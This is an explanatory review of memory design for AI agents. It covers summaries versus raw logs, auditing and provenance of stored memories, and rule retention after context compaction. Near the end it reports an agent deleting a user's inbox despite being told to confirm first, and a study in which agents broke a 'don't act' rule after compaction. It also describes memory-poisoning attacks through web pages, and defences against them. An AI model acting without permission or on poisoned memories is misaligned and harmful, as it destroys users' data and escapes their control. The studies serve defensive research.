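General knowledge is a good guide to most scenes. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, asked people to list the objects they would expect in places such as a kitchen or an office, without showing them a picture. The first object people listed was in the experiment's photographs 85% of the time. Other people studied the photographs and then recalled the objects in them. They were wrong 9% of the time when they named an expected object and 18% of the time when they named an unexpected one.

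Expectations caused more memory errors when a scene was unusual. In one case, 19% of people recalled a tablecloth in a dining room that had none. In a 1981 study by Brewer and Treyens, 30% recalled books in an office without any. Steyvers and Hemmer argue that false-memory experiments exaggerate the problem because researchers deliberately remove the expected item, and such scenes are rare in ordinary life.

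Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan (1991) put this idea into a formula. In their task, people recalling where they had seen a dot tended to place it too close to the centre of its region. They proposed that people average an imprecise memory of the location with their knowledge of the category, in this case the region. Sampaio and Wang (2018) describe a rival explanation, in which the memory itself is unbiased but people rule out locations beyond the region's boundary.

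Hemmer and Steyvers (2009), in *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, derive the average from Bayes' rule. With one memory trace, it is

estimate = w × trace + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + trace variance)

The prior is what the person expects before consulting the memory, and variance measures how widely values spread around their mean. A vague memory has a high trace variance, so it gets little weight.

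Suppose a manager's orders average 100 boxes, with a variance of 400. The manager dimly remembers an order of 140, and the errors in memories this vague have a variance of 1,200. The weight w on the memory is 400 / (400 + 1,200) = 0.25, so the best estimate is 0.25 × 140 + 0.75 × 100 = 110. Over many orders, the average squared error is 1,200 for trusting the memory alone, 400 for always answering 100, and 300 for the mixed estimate.

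The mixed estimate does badly on unusual orders. If an order was really for 160 boxes, the mixed estimates average 115 and their expected squared error is 2,100, compared with 1,200 from memory alone. With these numbers, mixing increases the expected squared error when an order is more than about 45 boxes from the average. If orders follow a normal curve, about one order in 40 is that far from the average.

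The manager also has to do the mixing only once. If the manager writes down 110 and later treats it as another vague memory, the next estimate is 102.5 and the average squared error rises from 300 to 356. Further rounds push the error towards 400, just as a story passed from person to person drifts towards what the tellers expect.

Hemmer and Steyvers tested the account by having 25 students recall the sizes of pictures they had seen of fruit, vegetables and abstract shapes. The students overestimated small items and underestimated large ones. Their recall of fruit and vegetables was also influenced by the usual size of the particular food. This second effect disappeared for the abstract shapes, about which they had no such knowledge.

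An exact record of what the manager said has a trace variance of zero, so w = 1, and under the formula the agent should use the record and ignore the prior. If a summary records only that the manager placed an order, the number is lost, and a model that has to give one can only guess a typical value. The Bayesian account therefore supports guessing when the evidence is poor, but it gives no reason to discard details from the record.

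### Gist, detail and two speeds of learning

Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store two separate traces of an event. The verbatim trace keeps surface details, such as the red jacket a bank robber wore, and the gist trace keeps the meaning, that someone robbed a bank. According to *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, verbatim traces fade faster, so people rely more on gist as time passes. Loterre, an online thesaurus of scientific terms, quotes Brainerd and Reyna, the theory's main authors, as saying that retrieving the gist supports both true memories and false ones that fit the meaning, while retrieving the verbatim trace suppresses the false ones. The theory also predicts that a false memory can outlast a true one, and *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* reports three experiments with 5- and 8-year-olds that fit this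 prediction.

The theory predicts that keeping the exact words protects an agent against plausible falsehoods, as it did for Zou's agent on the word lists, and that a summary alone does not. Unlike a verbatim trace, stored text lasts until someone deletes it, although a search may fail to find it. Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, finds the theory illuminating on word lists but less useful for explaining misinformation effects. Keeping exact text doesn't protect agents from misinformation, since the original claim may be false.

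Complementary learning systems theory explains why a brain might need two memory stores. A neural network that learns quickly from each new experience can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic interference. According to the theory, the hippocampus records episodes quickly, while the cortex learns general patterns slowly, as the brain replays new episodes mixed with older ones. Ding and colleagues take this as a reason for agents to consolidate raw episodes selectively instead of keeping them all. They consider the typical failure of episodic memory in agents to be "undisciplined accumulation" rather than forgetting.

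The theory suggests a narrower conclusion for agents, that lessons should be written from many original episodes at once. Interference arises because memories in a network share connections, whereas adding a file to a disk leaves the other files intact. The slow store also learns from replayed episodes, and a model that rewrites its last summary has no episodes to replay. Writing from many episodes at once also fits the advantage of larger batches that Zhang and colleagues found.

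Some designs imitate the brain more closely than they may need to. *eMEM* (2026), a memory system for agents that move through physical space, at first keeps each observation's text alongside a summary. A later process, modelled loosely on sleep, deletes the text of observations older than a set age (one hour by default) and keeps only the summary. An agent that records its surroundings all day has some reason to delete the text, but a chat assistant has less, because a million tokens of English take up only about four megabytes. The tighter limit is the context window, and an agent can save room there without deleting anything from the disk.

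### Before or after the question

Designers can have a model reconstruct events when it writes a memory. The model selects which details to keep and saves its account, and the system then discards the original record. Designers can instead have the system keep the original record, so that a model reconstructs events from it only when it has a question to answer.

*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) gives the basic argument for waiting. Compression cannot add information about future answers. If X is the raw record, S a summary made only from X, and A the answer to a later question, then

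I(A; S) ≤ I(A; X)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The details most at risk are ones that seem minor at the time, such as exact values, units, dates, negations and options the user rejected.

This inequality applies to a reader that uses everything it receives. A real model may overlook a fact in a long text but find it in a short one, so a summary could still produce better answers. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether summaries do.

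*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compared two versions of a memory system that differed only in what they stored, with the same search method and answering model. One stored the conversation verbatim in chunks of 512 characters. The other stored facts, decisions and events that a model had extracted, each with a short supporting quotation. On LoCoMo, the verbatim version answered 43.9% of questions correctly and the extracted version 28.0%. On LongMemEval, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%.

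Extracted facts are also shorter than chunks, so An tested how much of the gap came from length by storing the conversation as single verbatim sentences. The results suggested that length explained 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap. Most of the rest came from lost content. Storing both chunks and extracted facts scored 42.5% and 64.6% on the two benchmarks, not clearly different from chunks alone. The main runs used GPT-4o models, which are now old, but the gap was just as wide when Claude models extracted the facts and answered the questions.

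*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one memory at a time. Each memory was a web page an agent had visited, stored as raw text, as a summary or as a structured record. A model wrote the summaries and structured records without access to the later questions. A second copy of the model then answered each question with and without the memory, with the same unrelated text in its context in both cases. The raw text raised accuracy by 32 points more on questions the page could answer than on comparable questions it couldn't. This difference was 6 points for the summary and −5 for the structured record, neither clearly different from zero.

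The raw pages were almost 30 times as long as the summaries, so Yang and colleagues also shortened the pages to see at what length the benefit disappeared.

| Raw text given to the model | Share of texts still containing the answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 100% | 34 points |
| Last 4,096 tokens | 84% | 31 points |
| Last 1,024 tokens | 48% | 19 points |
| Same length as the summary | 29% | 8 points |

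Shortened texts helped about as much as whole pages if they kept the answer, and didn't help if they had lost it. The summaries did not clearly beat keeping only the end of the page. A better summary writer might narrow the gap with whole pages, since the structured format suited lessons about procedures more than facts, and the prompt could have asked for exact values. On two coding benchmarks, even raw memories made no measurable difference, so these results apply to recalling facts.

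In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared complete systems, including a deliberately simple one of their own. It splits the history into overlapping 256-token passages, finds the 128 closest to the question, and has a second model pick the best 15. In six of seven tests, it beat every other memory system they compared. It scored 48.3% on the MemoryAgentBench benchmark. Extracting separate facts lowered this to 28.7%, and adding summaries lowered it to 42.5%, mainly because of worse answers to questions about conflicting information. Extra summaries can therefore hurt performance even when the raw text is still available, although An found no clear harm.

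Keeping the raw record doesn't help if the search misses the evidence. When one change had altered several other facts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82% of questions correctly if given all the relevant messages, but only 4% if Bao and colleagues' system had to find them. The best of the other memory systems reached 9%. Searches can miss these messages because a new delivery date may change the production schedule, yet a question about the schedule may share no words with the message that gave the new date.

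Scores from different studies are hard to compare. On LoCoMo, plain search over raw text scored 61% in one study and 94% in another, with different models and search settings. A new design that beats plain search may have beaten a weak version of it. Bao and colleagues suspect this happened in several earlier comparisons.

### Summaries with a way back

TierMem, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, introduced, keeps both forms. It saves the whole conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens that the system never changes. A model writes short summaries of each page, and every summary carries a link to the pages that support it. A question then goes through up to four steps:

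1. The system finds the most relevant summaries.
2. A small model called a router decides whether they contain enough to answer the question.
3. If they do, the system answers from the summaries. If they don't, it reads the linked pages and, where necessary, searches the rest of the log.
4. After reading the log, it can save what it found as a new summary, again with links.

To train the router, the researchers answered questions once from summaries and once from the log. They used the questions they could answer only from the log as examples of when to consult it. In later training, they penalised the router for consulting the log unnecessarily.

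The token counts below include the router's own reading.

| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| LoCoMo, TierMem | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| LoCoMo, always the log | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |
| LongMemEval, summaries only | 67.8% | 380 | 5.4 |
| LongMemEval, TierMem | 75.2% | 4,895 | 10.0 |
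| LongMemEval, always the log | 80.8% | 7,298 | 13.6 |

TierMem recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost to summarizing on LoCoMo and a little over half on LongMemEval. Including the router's tokens, it cut input tokens by 46% on LoCoMo and 33% on LongMemEval. The paper's figure of 54.1% for LoCoMo leaves out the router.

The links made a modest difference. Without them, the system had to search the whole log, and accuracy on questions where it consulted the log fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. When the researchers asked the same questions in three rounds, saving new summaries cut average token use from 3,958 to 2,419, and accuracy stayed within a point. Repeated questions are the best case for saving new summaries, though, and the main results above did not use this method.

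TierMem's weak point is the router, which has to judge from a summary whether the summary left something out. It caught 71.7% of the questions that needed the log. Some omissions are visible, as when a summary says that Joanna recommended a book series but doesn't name it. Others leave no sign, as in Zhu and colleagues' example, where a summary turns a severe peanut allergy into "dietary preferences" and the user later asks whether a snack is safe. If the summary hadn't mentioned food at all, the router would have even less reason to check the log. When a mistake could be dangerous, it would be safer to always check the log, whatever the router decides.

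The same approach can work with images. In *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an agent sees several backpacks on different shopping pages and must later describe the zipper on the one the user bought. A text summary would probably omit the zipper. The paper's system tracks each item's changing price and availability but also links every entry to the original images and dialogue. It improved average performance by 8% to 10% over the strongest alternative.

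### Rebuilding an answer from linked evidence

MRAgent, described in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (Ji, Li and Hooi, 2026), relies more on reconstruction when it receives a question. The idea comes from research on human recall, in which one recovered detail cues the next. The system stores a graph, a network of linked items. *Cues* are keywords such as names, *contents* are events and facts, and *tags* are short labels that describe how a cue relates to a content.

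Suppose someone asks what Caroline was doing when Nate won a video game tournament. An ordinary search returns many messages about tournaments and nothing about Caroline. MRAgent starts from the cue "Nate", reads the tags, and opens only the events that look relevant. One of them dates the tournament to July. The model then uses July as a new cue, finds what Caroline did that month, and stops when it has enough to answer.

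Ji and colleagues prove that a system allowed at least two searches can do strictly more if it chooses each search after seeing earlier results than if it fixes them all in advance. For example, a system wouldn't know to search for "July" until it learns that July matters. The experiments matter more than the proof, because the proof doesn't show that a given model will choose its searches well.

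MRAgent scored 84.2% on LoCoMo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 68.3% for the best of five alternatives. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 88.3%, compared with 78.6%. On LongMemEval with Gemini, MRAgent used 118,000 tokens per sample, including those used to build the graph. The alternatives used between 245,000 and 3.3 million because they did more analysis in advance. MRAgent took 586 seconds per sample, slightly longer than the fastest alternative, which took 533.

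These results separate reconstruction at reading from reconstruction at writing less cleanly than the paper's title suggests. A language model builds the graph, including its tags, facts and topic summaries, before anyone asks a question. A poor tag can hide a relevant event, and careful searching can't correct a fact that the model extracted wrongly. Plain search scored only 61% on LoCoMo, so a stronger version might have narrowed MRAgent's lead. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that questions needing many steps take longer, and that the graph keeps growing because the system never updates or consolidates it.

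### The case for summaries

The most obvious reason to summarize is cost. TierMem's summaries needed 260 input tokens per LoCoMo question, about a twenty-eighth of what the log needed. But a model has to write the summaries first, which some systems make slow and expensive. Bao and colleagues' simple system loaded a conversation of nearly a million tokens in 20 minutes, while the other systems that finished took between 3 and 27 hours. In An's experiment, verbatim chunks cost 65% more per question than extracted facts but produced more correct answers, so the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at $12.50 for chunks and $11.90 for facts. Summaries save the most when an agent uses each one many times and the questions rarely depend on details.

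Long histories can also make a model perform worse. In Bao and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, scores were similar with 5 to 60 passages but fell by nearly 15 points with 120. Selecting fewer passages avoids this without rewriting any of them. Stronger models may have less need for selection. On MEME, a benchmark of changing facts, GPT-4o-mini scored 29% with the full history and 39% with selected passages, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 63% with the full history and 43% with selected passages.

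Raw text has a related weakness when the conversation doesn't contain the answer. On LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, An's system correctly refused 15.0% with extracted facts but only 6.5% with chunks of raw text. The chunks often contained something close to an answer, and the model used it. Both rates are poor, and An attributes the difference to storing less rather than to extracting well.

Summaries should also help an agent apply old experience to new tasks, because a general method is more useful for this than the details of one past task. The evidence is mixed. In one of An's tests, using extracted facts gave correct answers to 81% of questions that combined several facts, compared with about 25% using chunks. But An had written each fact to fit the extraction format, and the advantage disappeared on ordinary conversations. *MemMachine* (2026) suggests that compression may suit coding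 agents and others whose tools produce very large outputs. It describes logs that compress events by a factor of 3 to 40, and proposes that agents read them for an overview and fetch the original episodes when precision matters. Compaction can work this way too, if the software saves the full context to disk first.

Privacy is the strongest reason not to keep everything. A complete log contains remarks nobody needs again, including things users said about other people, and a breach exposes all of it. Ji and colleagues name privacy and data governance as concerns for any agent with persistent memory. A log that the system never changes also needs an exception for users' deletion requests.

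Information from a deleted log may remain in summaries. If the summaries link to their sources, the software can find the affected ones, as it does after a correction. Without links, someone has to search the summaries for traces of the deleted information and can easily miss a reworded fact. A service could reasonably delete raw conversations after a fixed period, provided its operators accept that nobody can check the remaining summaries against them afterwards.

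## Can people audit what an agent remembers?

Keeping the original conversation lets someone check whether a memory is accurate, but an audit has to establish more than that. If an agent books an unloading crew for the wrong Thursday and the purchasing manager asks why, an auditor needs to find out what the agent's memory held at the time, what evidence the record came from, how the record had changed since a model first wrote it, and whether the agent relied on it when booking the crew.

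In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an action from what supported it, because a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from evidence to action.

### What a readable memory file leaves out

A user who opens an agent's notes and reads "Delivery is on Thursday" learns what the agent remembers today. If a model has rewritten the file since the booking, the user can't tell what it contained when the booking was made. The file also doesn't show that the manager said "I think", that an older record listed Tuesday, or which later tasks loaded the line into the context window.

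To answer those questions, an auditor needs every version of each record and a list of the records the model received before each action. MemDoctor, the system Jiang and colleagues built to study memory errors, keeps both because it logs the input and output of every model call.

The log helped the researchers find where wrong answers began. Their assistant, which remembered images as well as text and ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters, got 467 of 1,711 questions about long illustrated conversations wrong. For each failure, they replaced each stage's output in turn with a correct version and checked whether the answer became right. This identified the faulty stage in 394 cases but not in the other 73.

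| Stage where the failure began | Kinds of error | Share of the 394 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The record omits or changes a fact, or loses or misdescribes something in an image | 18% |
| Update | A merge drops a fact or buries it in a longer record | 10% |
| Retrieve | The search misses the right record, or other records distract the model | 34% |
| Answer | The model reasons badly or invents an answer | 38% |

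The first three stages account for 62% of these failures, so an auditor who examined only how the model answered would miss most of the causes. Someone who read only the memory file would miss even more, because 72% of the failures began at retrieval or later, and in those the memory had no fault. The exact shares depend on this model and design, and would differ in a system with better search.

### How an error acquires a citation

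Jiang and colleagues then used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, to test how planted errors spread. They chose questions the system had answered correctly and introduced an error at one stage at a time. In one case, they changed a saving of "20–40%" in a record to "a significant amount". The software then replayed the rest of the conversation, including later merges, and asked the question again.

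Replaying a conversation can change an answer even if every fact stays the same, because models respond to small differences in wording. So for each error they planted in memory, the researchers also ran a matched control, which usually just reversed the order of the sentences in the same records. The table leaves out two kinds of image error, which had only 12 cases each.

| Planted error | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control | Wrong answers that quoted the damaged record |
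|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact removed at writing | 130 | 28% | 3% | 62% |
| Fact changed at writing | 133 | 45% | 2% | 97% |
| Fact lost in a merge | 11 | 45% | 0% | 80% |
| Right record ranked too low | 289 | 45% | No control | Not applicable |

Changing a fact in memory produced about 60 wrong answers, and 97% of them quoted the altered record as evidence. The record existed and contained what the model quoted, so someone who checked these answers against the memory would approve them. They could find the error only by checking a source outside the memory, such as the original conversation.

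Duplicate evidence gave some protection. Changing a fact made 71% of answers wrong when no other record or image held it, compared with 3% after the control. When another record or image still held the fact, the figures were 12% and 2%. Merging duplicates saves space but can remove this safeguard. Correct copies helped much less in Zou's experiment, probably because the model had to choose between versions when it wrote the memory.

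### Can a model find its own errors?

MemDoctor asks the model that built the memory to diagnose its own wrong answers, working backwards:

1. The model lists the facts the question needs and looks for them in the records it received. If they are all there but lead to a different answer, the fault is in the answer stage.
2. If a fact is missing, the model searches records that ranked too low to reach it. Finding the fact there points to retrieval.
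3. It then searches earlier versions of the records. A fact that exists only in an old version points to an update.
4. If no version states the fact correctly, the fault is in the write stage, and the model rewrites the record from the original conversation.

The software accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the evidence the model cites. In a test on 247 failures with known causes, the model named the right stage in 67% of cases and recovered the correct answer in 62%. The 67% figure is generous because the model had up to five rounds, learned after each one whether its answer was still wrong, and got credit for naming the right stage in any round. In the first round, before it knew that anything was wrong, it found no fault in a third of all the failures and in two-thirds of those involving changed facts.

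Checking each stage separately still worked better than asking for a single overall diagnosis. An early version read the whole log in one call and attributed the failure to the answer stage in 74% of its first diagnoses. Its repairs recovered 32% of failures, compared with 31% for answering again more carefully. The first version that checked the stages separately recovered 60%.

In ordinary use, nobody tells the model which answers are wrong. Under those conditions, MemDoctor corrected 94 of the small model's 467 wrong answers but made 44 of its 1,244 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. Self-diagnosis can therefore help with maintenance, but it is a poor substitute for an outside audit. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a check against memory will miss a wrong value if every record and version repeats it.

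### Poorly cited or unsupported?

An auditor can avoid this problem by checking each record against the conversation. Some systems make this easier by having the model cite the passages it used when it wrote the record. But the citations may be incomplete, so a record that looks unsupported may be correct.

Liu and Zhao measured how often this happens in 400 memory records. They treated a memory as a derivation, a conclusion that has to follow from what came before it. They split each record into claims that all have to hold. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved there, that there was a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. They judged every record twice, first with only the cited passages and then with up to 12 more that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation.

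The cited passages were not enough to support 187 of the 400 records, which was 42.5% of the records in one set of conversations and 51.0% in the other. In each set, the wider history supported about 60% of these, so an auditor who deleted every poorly cited record would have deleted 112 sound memories. Another 78 of the 400 records remained unsupported even with the wider history, and nine were impossible to settle.

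Poorly cited records need better links, while unsupported ones need correction or deletion. A record judged unsupported may still have support that the search missed. Language models assigned most of the labels, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of those in a sample.

These judgments are hard to automate because the evidence for one record can be spread over several conversations. Liu and Zhao tested models on false records that combined plausible facts from separate passages and claimed a connection that nothing in the history established. A Qwen model caught only 8.6% of these when it judged each record as a whole and 11.4% when it judged the claims separately. The plausible facts made the false connection convincing. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant text, the share of false records that models accepted fell from between 65% and 88% to 10% or less.

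An automatic checker can reject sound memories simply because it has more to check. When Liu and Zhao added four claims already known to be true to the list to be checked for each valid record, the share of these records that a Gemma model approved fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. Llama's share fell from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

### Recording each step as it happens

Software can record much of a memory's origin when the agent writes it, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system that does this in five steps:

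1. **Sign the entry.** The software adds the writer's identity, the time, and hashes of the source and the prompt. A hash is a short code that changes if the text changes. The software then signs the whole entry with the writer's private key, so any later alteration makes the signature invalid.
2. **Add it to a log.** A hash of the entry goes into an append-only log. The log is a Merkle tree, which combines all the hashes into one at the top, so changing an old entry changes the top hash too. Deleting a memory adds a marker to the log and leaves the old hash in place.
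3. **Link it to its parents.** The software links the new record to the older ones in the context window when the model wrote it. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much that parent influenced the record.
4. **Pass on distrust.** The record inherits a trust level t from its parents, as described below.
5. **Check actions.** Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the software checks the records behind it. If any of them descends from an untrusted source, it can block the action or ask the user.

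Trust levels run from 0 for a trusted source to 3 for an external one, such as a web page. A new record c takes the worst level among the parents p whose influence exceeds a threshold τ:

t(c) = max { t(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Parent links matter because a memory can have a valid signature and still come from a bad source. Suppose a web page contains false bank details for a supplier, and the agent stores a summary of the page under its own signature. The signature is valid because the agent did write the summary, but it doesn't identify the page as the source. In Ouyang and Hou's simulations of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one kind, while signatures with parent links stopped all three.

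Those attacks followed fixed scripts, so they tested the mechanism rather than a model's behaviour. In a test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

By default, the system trusts any record without parents, so a summary of a malicious page would pass if the software failed to record the page as its parent. Distrust can also be lost in a long chain of records. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later weight is 0.7 times the one before, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. This is below the threshold of τ = 0.3, so the fifth record doesn't inherit the distrust.

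Operators can choose stricter settings, but each has a drawback. Giving every parent a weight of 1 prevents the fading, but it also marks records that took nothing from the untrusted page. Refusing sensitive actions based on records without parents closes the other gap, but in the simulations it also blocked a legitimate instruction that a user had saved directly. Writing an entry takes about a fifth of a millisecond, so computing time is not an obstacle.

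Because the log holds hashes rather than text, an operator could delete a private memory and still prove that it once existed. But Ouyang and Hou assume that the computer running the agent is trustworthy and keeps the keys safe. An auditor who doubts the operator would need earlier copies of the top hash, stored elsewhere, to detect later changes to the log. Even those copies would not reveal an entry that the operator falsified from the start.

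### Tracing an answer backwards

Many agents keep a transcript but no links between its parts. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a system that tries to recover those links afterwards. The system takes a phrase from the agent's answer and uses an existing attribution method to score how much each earlier message contributed to it. Some attribution methods use a model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model drew on each part of the text.

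Tokengeist then repeats the process. If a high-scoring message came from the user, the trace stops there. If it came from the agent, Tokengeist traces what that message depended on. If it is a tool's output, Tokengeist finds the request that produced it and traces where the details in that request came from.

In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer their travel insurance will cover a full refund. A single round of attribution points to the message just before, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist finds an earlier message in which the agent had decided the customer was eligible. It traces that decision to the customer's health reason and a booking record that showed the insurance, then traces the lookup of that record to the customer's ID. Tang and colleagues call a single round's failure to get past the agent's own intermediate messages "provenance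 collapse".

On a set of airline and retail conversations, repeating the attribution raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based methods. The recovered paths between the sources and the answer were less accurate. With Llama 3.1 and the simpler attention method, Tokengeist found 89% of the sources but scored only 52.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missing and false links.

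Language models produced the reference answers, though people checked a sample of them. The tests also didn't cover memories that persist over many sessions, where a summary may be all that remains of an early message. Tokengeist can't trace a claim to a conversation that the operator has deleted.

### What a complete history can prove

With good records, an auditor could show that the manager sent the message on 2 November, that a merge removed "I think", and that "Delivery is on Thursday" was in the context window when the agent booked the crew. The auditor could also follow links in those records from a summary to the original text, as in TierMem, and from a corrected fact to the conclusions that need repair.

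None of this proves that the supplier moved the delivery. If the manager misheard, the memory will be false even though every signature is valid and every link is correct. Tang and colleagues warn that tracing a response to its sources doesn't show that it is true, complete or safe to act on. Authority labels don't show this either. To check the date, the auditor still needs the supplier's order confirmation.

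It is also harder to prove that the model relied on a record than that it received one. The log shows that the model received the record, but the model might have made the same booking without it. Attribution scores only estimate the record's influence. A more direct test is to rerun the decision several times with and without the record, much as Jiang and colleagues compared each planted error with a harmless edit. If the agent books the same crew either way, the record probably made little difference.

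### Asking the user

Users are well placed to correct an agent's stored memories of their preferences, since they know what they want now. They are less reliable at correcting memories of who said something, because people often misremember which ideas were theirs.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of solutions to problems and then write a sentence about each idea, doing each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. About a week later, the participants reread the sentences and said where the idea and the wording had come from. Overall, they identified the idea's source correctly 65.8% of the time. The table shows the estimated accuracy for each combination.

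| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92.4% |
| Person alone | With AI | 64.0% |
| With AI | Person alone | 37.7% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% |

People who had written about an AI idea in their own words usually claimed the idea as theirs, so they identified its source correctly less often than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants saw only the sentence during the test, and they may have judged the idea's source from the sentence's wording. They also said they remembered working on 39% of unfamiliar sentences about problems they had seen, and they overestimated their accuracy about the ideas by 12%.

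If a model has recorded an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision, the user may make the same mistake when reviewing the record and approve it.

The way an agent asks can make this worse. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some of them answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One question mentioned where the robbers had dropped off their car, though they had arrived on foot. Everyone then took a memory test.

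People accepted 10.8% of the five false details if they went straight to the test, 21.6% after a written survey, and 36.4% after an interview with a language-model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. A week later, the group interviewed by that chatbot accepted 36.8%. When a chatbot asked the same questions from a fixed script, people accepted 26.8%, not clearly more than after the survey. The experiment therefore shows the danger of an interviewer that confirms false details, rather than of chatbots in general.

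An agent that asks "You confirmed Thursday, didn't you?" suggests the answer it is trying to check. It would be safer to first ask what the user remembers, then show the original message with its sender and date. If the user's memory and the message disagree about who said what, the message is the better evidence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems to keep logs, but those rules do not yet apply. This legal category includes certain uses in areas such as hiring and credit. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation.

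The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. As of December 2026, Article 12 therefore does not yet require anyone to log what a high-risk agent remembers.

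Even when Article 12 applies, it does not mention changes to memory. It lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and that list, reproduced in *Article 12 Record Keeping*, includes the times of use and the input data that led to a match. The Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*.

The duty could still cover memory changes indirectly. If an agent that screens job applicants rewrites its notes about what makes a good candidate, the change could create a risk of unfair decisions, so there is a strong case for logging it. But a provider could argue that logging the applications and the agent's scores is enough. An auditor might then see that the agent scored two similar applicants differently, but not that its notes had changed between the two. An agent that only books deliveries would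 probably not count as high-risk, so Article 12 would not require its operator to log anything.

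## Do an agent's goals and rules survive a long task?

An audit can show that an agent broke a rule, but it comes too late to prevent the violation. Suppose the purchasing manager tells the agent not to book an unloading crew without approval. Days later, when the agent is about to book a crew, it has to take the rule into account without being asked about it.

Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment. In 1990 Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel published a way to study it in the laboratory. They gave people a memory task and also asked them to press a key whenever a certain word, such as "rake", appeared. Older people recalled words less well than younger people but pressed the key just as reliably, so remembering to act is partly separate from remembering facts. People pressed the key more reliably when the target word was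 unfamiliar or when they could use a reminder.

People often have to remember an intention without being prompted, unlike a fact they recall to answer a question. They forget intentions more often when they are absorbed in something else, when an interruption comes at the wrong time, or when the cue doesn't stand out. Someone who forgets to stop at the post office to mail a letter can usually say afterwards what they meant to do.

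An agent doesn't need a cue to recall a rule that is in its context window, because the model reads the whole window at each step. After compaction, the rule remains in the window only if the summary includes it. People tend to remember what they intended to do but miss the moment to do it, while an agent can also lose the intention itself.

### An inbox after compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported telling an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watching it delete her inbox. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran an experiment based on this incident. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, software replaced it with a summary. A scripted message then told the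 agent to carry on but did not give it permission to delete anything.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent broke the rule by deleting emails in 28 of these (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule, the agent broke it in 2 (8%).

### Progress survives better than rules

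That experiment used one fairly small model and a short task. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on tasks that take hours. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program it can run but whose source code it can't see. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model.

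They compared five ways of making room in the context window:

- *Self-summarization*, the usual default, has the agent's own model write a summary that replaces the history.
- *Tool-output pruning* also deletes older tool results as the agent works.
- *Filesystem offloading* saves the full history to a file before summarizing and tells the agent where to find it.
- *Reasoning discarding* removes the model's older reasoning before it writes the summary.
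- *Small-model summarization* has a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary.

None of the other methods clearly beat self-summarization, and some did much worse with particular models. When Haiku wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same.

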